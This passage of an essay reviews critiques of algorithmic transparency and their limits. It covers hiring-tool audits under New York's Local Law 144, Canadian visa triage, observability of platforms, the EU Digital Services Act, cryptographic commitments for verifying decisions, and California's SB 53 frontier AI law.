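Local Law 144 relies partly on such individuals, in this case job seekers, to avoid employers with biased tools. Wright and colleagues' students had training for the search but still clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were. Even a job seeker who found and understood a report couldn't reliably compare the tool with human reviewers, because no law requires employers to publish those reviewers' bias. Someone who avoids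 a tool with a ratio of 0.75 may end up with a recruiter whose ratio is 0.6.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that transparency produces accountability only if there is a critical audience, meaning people who are informed, interested and willing to challenge what they see. They borrow the idea from writing on glitches in digital art. A glitch can make viewers think about the technology behind an image, but only if they notice it and consider it meaningful. Most people assume the device is faulty.

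Ananny and Crawford's best example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. The government made it open source so that anyone could examine it. The developers said that very few people looked at the documentation, and they felt that people had become less inclined to contest the results. Openness had apparently made the model more credible even though few people had checked it. This is the developers' impression, not a measurement, but it suggests how transparency could weaken accountability.

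Expert audiences have limits as well. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, another British government model. The office used the same type of model itself, which made it well qualified to review Pensim2 but unlikely to question whether that type was suitable. Kemper and Kolkman's argument doesn't require every citizen to read the documentation, though, and the face-analysis audits suggest that a few competent critics with different interests may be enough.

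People applying for Canadian visas have strong reasons to want to understand how the system works. The immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary visas by complexity and to approve the eligibility of some automatically. Officers make all refusals. The department has published an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. It has also published a review by the National Research Council, which praised the model for its transparency. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration.

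About 5% of the posts were directly about temporary visas. The people who wrote them hardly ever discussed the algorithm. They compared refusal letters, bank balances and waiting times to work out what the department wanted. One described a friend who had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours and whose refusal letter cited insufficient finances. Others asked whether holding a US visa would speed things up. The official assessment rated the system as having "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, while applicants wrote about delays that threatened job offers, and one wanted her parents with her when she gave birth.

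Das and colleagues conclude that the system is open to auditors but not to applicants, and that the assessment misses the costs of waiting and the way nationality affects people's experience. Their evidence is limited because Reddit users don't represent all applicants and the posts don't show whether anyone had read the assessment. Officers make the refusals, so even a perfect explanation of the sorting software would not have told the traveller why C$1,500 was too little. Clear criteria for sufficient funds probably would have helped applicants. The study therefore supports the claim that the department disclosed the wrong things for applicants more than the claim that disclosure can't help them.

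### Harm, secrecy and partial openness

Transparency can also harm the people it exposes. Ananny and Crawford cite the Underground Railroad, the secret network that helped enslaved people escape in the United States. It depended on communications that slaveholders couldn't read. Groups with little power often need somewhere private to debate and plan.

Companies use a similar argument to protect trade secrets and to stop people gaming their systems. But people escaping slavery were hiding from those who had power over them, while a company with a secret scoring system has power over the people it hides the system from. The argument from harm is therefore much stronger for protecting the people a system judges than for protecting its owner, although gaming is a real problem for systems such as spam filters.

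Wright and colleagues cite research on hiring in which employers' diversity statements persuaded some minority applicants to reveal more about themselves. The extra information then exposed them to biased decisions.

But people can also suffer from being invisible. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for a company that sells bias audits, urge the city to abolish the exemption. The exemption has a statistical basis, since one decision in a group of five applicants changes the selection rate by 20 percentage points. Pooling several years of data would help more than publishing such unstable figures.

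Ananny and Crawford compare two leaks to show that openness comes in degrees. WikiLeaks released its entire database of military logs from the war in Afghanistan, and redacted some of it only because its press partners insisted. Edward Snowden refused to publish his whole collection of surveillance documents and let journalists he trusted decide what the public needed to see. Ananny and Crawford worry that calls for transparency hide such differences unless people say what kind of accountability they want.

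Access to software also comes in degrees. Cen and Alur distinguish access to a system's training data, training procedure, general design and finished model. They argue that auditors should at least be able to submit their own inputs to the finished model and see the outputs, which reveals how it behaves without exposing the code. This limitation is more a criticism of how people argue about transparency than of transparency itself, since a supporter of disclosure can accept any of these levels of access.

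### Transparency and trust

Ananny and Crawford found little good evidence for the common belief that transparency makes people trust organisations. Trust depends on what an organisation discloses and when, and on whether people find the information clear, accurate and relevant. Those who hold information can also distrust the people who would receive it. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, refused to publish his submarine designs because he feared people would use them to sink ships.

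Later evidence is also mixed. Openness seems to have led readers to trust the 2050 Calculator more than they had reason to, and explanations can lead people to follow an AI system's wrong answers. Disclosure can also put people off. Wright and colleagues cite a 2018 field experiment by Andreas Leibbrandt and John List, which found that equal opportunity statements, though meant to reassure job seekers, can reduce applications from minorities. The experiment is only indirectly relevant to algorithmic systems, because such statements describe an employer's intentions rather than how a tool works, and because it measured decisions to apply, which may depend on more than trust.

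Disclosure can help accountability by lowering trust. A job seeker who reads that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 ought to trust it less, and may then have a reason to complain. Disclosure does more harm when it reassures people about a system that nobody has checked.

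## What has been proposed beyond disclosure

### Ten questions about accountability

Ananny and Crawford end their article by turning each of the ten limitations into a question about accountability. They argue that people can learn from how transparency fails. If exposure doesn't embarrass a company, for example, people should investigate why.

| Limitation | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Power | What imbalance of power lets the system's owner ignore exposure? |
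| Harm | Who risks suffering harm, and who risks causing it? |
| Occlusion | Where does the system direct people's attention when there is too much information? |
| False binaries | Which kind or degree of visibility would bring about the result people want? |
| Individual burden | Do people have the motivation, skills and associations to oversee the system together? |
| Trust | How do confidence and suspicion spread, and where does this require transparency? |
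| Boundary work | What kinds of authority and expertise does the system create and use? |
| Seeing over understanding | Who decides which changes matter, and who can experiment with the system as well as watch it? |
| Technical limits | Do people understand the system well enough to use it, and should anyone build it at all? |
| Limits of time | Who is responsible for the system at different times? |

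The question about technical limits matters most in practice. When Google's engineers couldn't trace the errors in their photo app, Ananny and Crawford would ask whether Google understood the app well enough to release it, whereas a believer in the transparency ideal would have wanted a better view of the system.

The questions help an investigator decide where to look, but they don't specify who must ask them, who must answer, or what happens after a bad answer. An official could work through all ten for New York's hiring law and find that job seekers lack the skills to oversee employers, but the law would still give the official no power to make an employer stop using a biased tool. Ananny and Crawford call the limitations "starting points for reconstructing accountability" and leave most of that reconstruction to later work.

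Crawford also kept working on disclosure. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which she wrote with six others, proposes that people who create a dataset publish a document explaining why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. This is consistent with "Seeing without knowing", which objects only to relying on disclosure alone. A datasheet also helps people look across a system slightly, because it records purposes and working practices that nobody could find in the data.

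### Observability

Rieder and Hofmann give a more practical answer. They think a regulator who opens a platform's black box will learn little, because the platform's behaviour comes from its software and its users together and keeps changing. Their alternative, observability, has three principles.

Rieder and Hofmann's first principle is to widen the scope of study. They want researchers to study Airbnb's effects on cities and Facebook's effects on public debate, as well as whether a ranking algorithm is biased. They judge platforms by the public interest, which they admit is a vague standard, and they want evidence good enough to support banning some technologies. They complain that companies refuse to release the data needed for independent studies and then cite the lack of such studies as evidence that they do no harm.

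The second principle is to observe platforms over time. Rieder and Hofmann describe four ways of getting the data, all of which had problems when they wrote in 2020:

| Source of data | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with chosen researchers | Social Science One, a scheme for studying Facebook's effect on elections | The company sets the terms and can end the scheme |
| Interfaces built for accountability | Facebook's Ad Library | Voluntary, and focused on political advertising |
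| Interfaces built for app developers | YouTube's list of related videos | Leaves out personalised recommendations |
| Scraping, or collecting what users see on their screens | 4,500 volunteers who recorded Google results before Germany's 2017 election | Platforms can block it or threaten the researchers |

In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were collecting the political adverts that volunteers saw.

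Germany already has a scheme of this kind for fuel. Petrol stations must report their prices in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, which makes them available to the public and to other companies' apps. Rieder and Hofmann offer this as a working example, though a petrol price is much simpler than a news feed. The price is the same for every customer and reveals nothing about them, whereas data about a feed can expose what its users read and write. Rieder and Hofmann accept that privacy may sometimes require less access.

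Rieder and Hofmann's third principle is to build up the capacity to use the data. Researchers, journalists and regulators ask different questions, and all of them need money, computing power and technical skill. Rieder and Hofmann suggest a publicly funded European Platform Observatory. In effect, they want governments to pay for the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman consider necessary for accountability.

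Observability deals well with change over time and with the burden on individuals. It does less about power, because an observatory that documents a harm can't make the platform stop causing it. Rieder and Hofmann acknowledge this and call observability a companion to regulation.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became fully applicable in February 2024, contains older disclosure rules and something closer to observability. Leerssen's *Outside the Black Box* (2024) compares the two. The DSA's strictest rules cover platforms with more than 45 million monthly users.

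One of the older rules requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommendation systems in plain language. Leerssen doubts this can work, because an explanation simple enough for everyone leaves out most of what the system does. X went further than the rule requires by publishing code from its ranking system. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that "releasing the code isn't that revealing".

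The newer rules let outsiders examine what platforms actually do. Large platforms must keep a searchable public archive of every advert they show, recording who paid for it and how the advertiser targeted it. Approved researchers can ask national regulators to order platforms to give them access to data that isn't public. Journalists and campaign groups may be able to claim access to public data.

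A public database of moderation decisions is less successful. Whenever a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to the European Commission for publication. By early 2024 the database held more than four billion statements. None links to the post it concerns, so a reader can see that a platform classed something as disinformation but can't check whether it was. Leerssen thinks links would be reasonable for decisions about political speech, but not for sensitive cases such as sexual images shared without consent.

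The same statement is more useful to the person whose post the platform removed. They know what the post said, and they can use the stated reason to appeal, go to an outside dispute body or sue. The disclosure is then part of accountability in the full sense, because the platform has to justify its decision to someone who can overrule it. The statement can serve this purpose even if it describes the moderation software badly.

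Leerssen mostly supports observability but makes two criticisms of it. One is that the word "observability" keeps "the same coupling of seeing and knowing" as "transparency". He makes this point in passing, and it does little to weaken the concept, since Rieder and Hofmann's third principle is about the work needed to turn data into knowledge.

Leerssen's more serious criticism is that the DSA treats researchers too much like "a deputy sheriff" by granting them access to non-public data only for research on "systemic risks", a broad category that includes threats to public health and civic debate. Exploratory work with no obvious link to enforcement can later lead to an investigation, and research can change a platform's conduct through publicity alone.

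### Proof without publication

Observability requires outsiders to see more, whereas *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes ways to check a decision while keeping its rule secret. A draft was already circulating when Ananny and Crawford's article appeared, so the proposal was not a reply to it.

Publishing a program's code may not settle even a simple question, such as whether a lottery was fair. An LSE blog post on accountable algorithms describes programs that draw random numbers from the computer's state at that moment, including network traffic and mouse movements. Nobody can recreate that state, so even someone with the full code can't rerun the draw.

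Kroll and colleagues use two tools from cryptography. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: an organisation publishes a string of digits that fixes its rule without revealing it, and can't later claim that the envelope contained a different rule. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Together they work as follows:

1. Before making any decisions, the organisation publishes a commitment to its rule.
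2. For each decision, it commits to the person's data and publishes a proof that the committed rule gives the announced result for that data.
3. Anyone can check the proof, and a court can still order the organisation to open the envelope.

A made-up lender shows how people can check a sum without seeing its parts. The lender gives applicants 3 points for each year in their job, takes away 5 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone with a total of zero or more. It keeps the weights secret but publishes a commitment to each:

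- C₁ = g^3 · h^r
- C₂ = g^(−5) · h^s

Here g and h are public values, and r and s are secret random numbers that hide the weights. The scheme uses arithmetic in which multiplying is easy but recovering the exponents is not feasible.

An applicant with four years in the job and one missed payment calculates C₁^4 · C₂, which equals g^7 · h^(4r+s). This is a commitment to the applicant's total of 7, which the applicant can calculate without knowing either weight. The lender then reveals the total and the value of 4r + s, and anyone can check that they match the commitment. A lender that wanted to reject this applicant by claiming a total of −2 could not feasibly find a second number that would make the false total match.

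In this version, two applicants who compare their totals can usually work out both weights. A full zero-knowledge proof prevents this by showing only that the total is at least zero.

The proof establishes that the lender used the same rule for everyone, but not that the rule is fair or that the record of a missed payment is correct. A lender that penalised people for living in certain postcodes could prove that it did so consistently. Organisations can also prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that it ignores postcodes, but someone has to decide which facts matter.

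*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system in which the public could verify that officials followed the rules for access to encrypted data, even when those rules are secret. People would know that officials had obeyed the law, but they couldn't judge the law itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that transparency duties should be based on public participation and community control instead of oversight by technical elites.

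The computation that proofs require is another obstacle, although it may be temporary. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described their proof system as a first step that still had to be extended beyond logistic regression, a simple statistical model. They also reported rapid progress in making proofs smaller and faster to check.

### A defence of transparency

The law professor Margot Kaminski thinks critics have given up on transparency too easily. In her handbook chapter *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020), she accuses them of attacking transparency's effectiveness and then weakening it by saying that corporate secrecy will keep the useful information from getting out anyway. If secrecy makes disclosure useless, the obvious remedy is to limit secrecy.

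The charge partly applies to Ananny and Crawford, whose example of data brokers is better evidence that secrecy is strong than that transparency is weak. It doesn't apply to their evidence about understanding, such as the case of Google's engineers.

*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* finds that over-broad trade secrecy claims were a problem for people seeking information about government algorithms. But it suggests that limiting secrecy might be easier than it sounds, because these people needed records of what the government wanted the algorithm to do and how it had tested the results, and rarely the secret code. The paper proposes that governments create those records and treat trade secrecy as a narrow exception.

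Kaminski's other work on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, suggests what stronger transparency would involve. *Binary Governance* (2019) describes combining individual rights with collaborative governance, in which companies and regulators develop the rules together. Kaminski argues that individual rights can help make this collaboration legitimate where the public has no other way to hold it to account. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2019) proposes using the assessments the law already requires to produce "multi-layered explanations" of algorithmic systems.

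Explaining a system at several levels might have helped applicants for Canadian visas, but only if someone had written one of the explanations to answer their questions.

### California's frontier AI law

Laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are a current test of these ideas. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which, according to Lawfare, would have required third-party audits.

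SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone kill more than 50 people. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the law firm ZwillGen both summarise its requirements. The main ones are:

| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it |
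|---|---|---|
| A report on each new model, with its intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, and whether outside evaluators took part | Large developers | The public |
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | The public |
| Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |
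| Summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Companies may remove details from the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

California's frontier AI law goes beyond disclosure. Large developers write their own frameworks but must then follow them, and must publish any significant change within thirty days, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's hiring law has no equivalent. But a company that expects enforcement has a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely, so that they are easier to meet.

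The government also has few ways to find out whether a company has broken its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI regulation, but its description of the law is hard to dispute. Whistleblowers may be less help than the law's supporters suggested. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

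Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a criticism very close to Ananny and Crawford's. It rates the law's volume of disclosure as strong but finds no check on whether anyone understands the documents. It also notes that the law requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. The resemblance doesn't show that Ananny and Crawford influenced the debate over the law, since people could easily notice these gaps without reading their paper.

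Supporters see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended an approach of "trust but verify", and in November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to putting it into practice, *Trust but Verify* (2026). The guide calls the law "a critical first step" and identifies three areas that need more work:

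- California has to strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate AI systems.
- The government needs enough information about serious incidents.
- The state has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities rise very quickly.

The first two proposals are about verification. A regulator can't do much with a company's risk assessment unless someone competent can test the claims in it, and an incident report is only as useful as the facts the company includes.

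It is also hard to keep evaluators independent. Two of the people who worked on the Carnegie guide have since joined AI companies, one Anthropic and the other OpenAI. Their moves don't discredit the guide, but they show how small the pool of experts is. Pamuk's worry about experts with ties to the companies they explain applies here too.

Mandatory audits may be the next step. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want them, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill, the Assure Act, would also extend the state's rules to model development. The audits would address the lack of verification much more directly than another published document. New York's experience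 with bias audits suggests that California would also need staff who can judge the auditors' work.

### How researchers cite the article now

Researchers cite Ananny and Crawford for claims of different strengths. In 2021, *Designing Accountable Systems* cited the article for the modest claim that transparency is not enough on its own. Leerssen cites it for a stronger claim, as one of several works that question whether opening the black box is "at all meaningful or feasible". *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* also takes up the fundamental criticism of transparency as an ideal, but its title shows that it aims for a better kind of transparency.

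"Seeing without knowing" is stronger as a criticism of the transparency ideal than as a reason to doubt that opening a system is worthwhile, since Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary. A researcher who cites them to dismiss a disclosure rule still has to show that nobody could use the information it would reveal.
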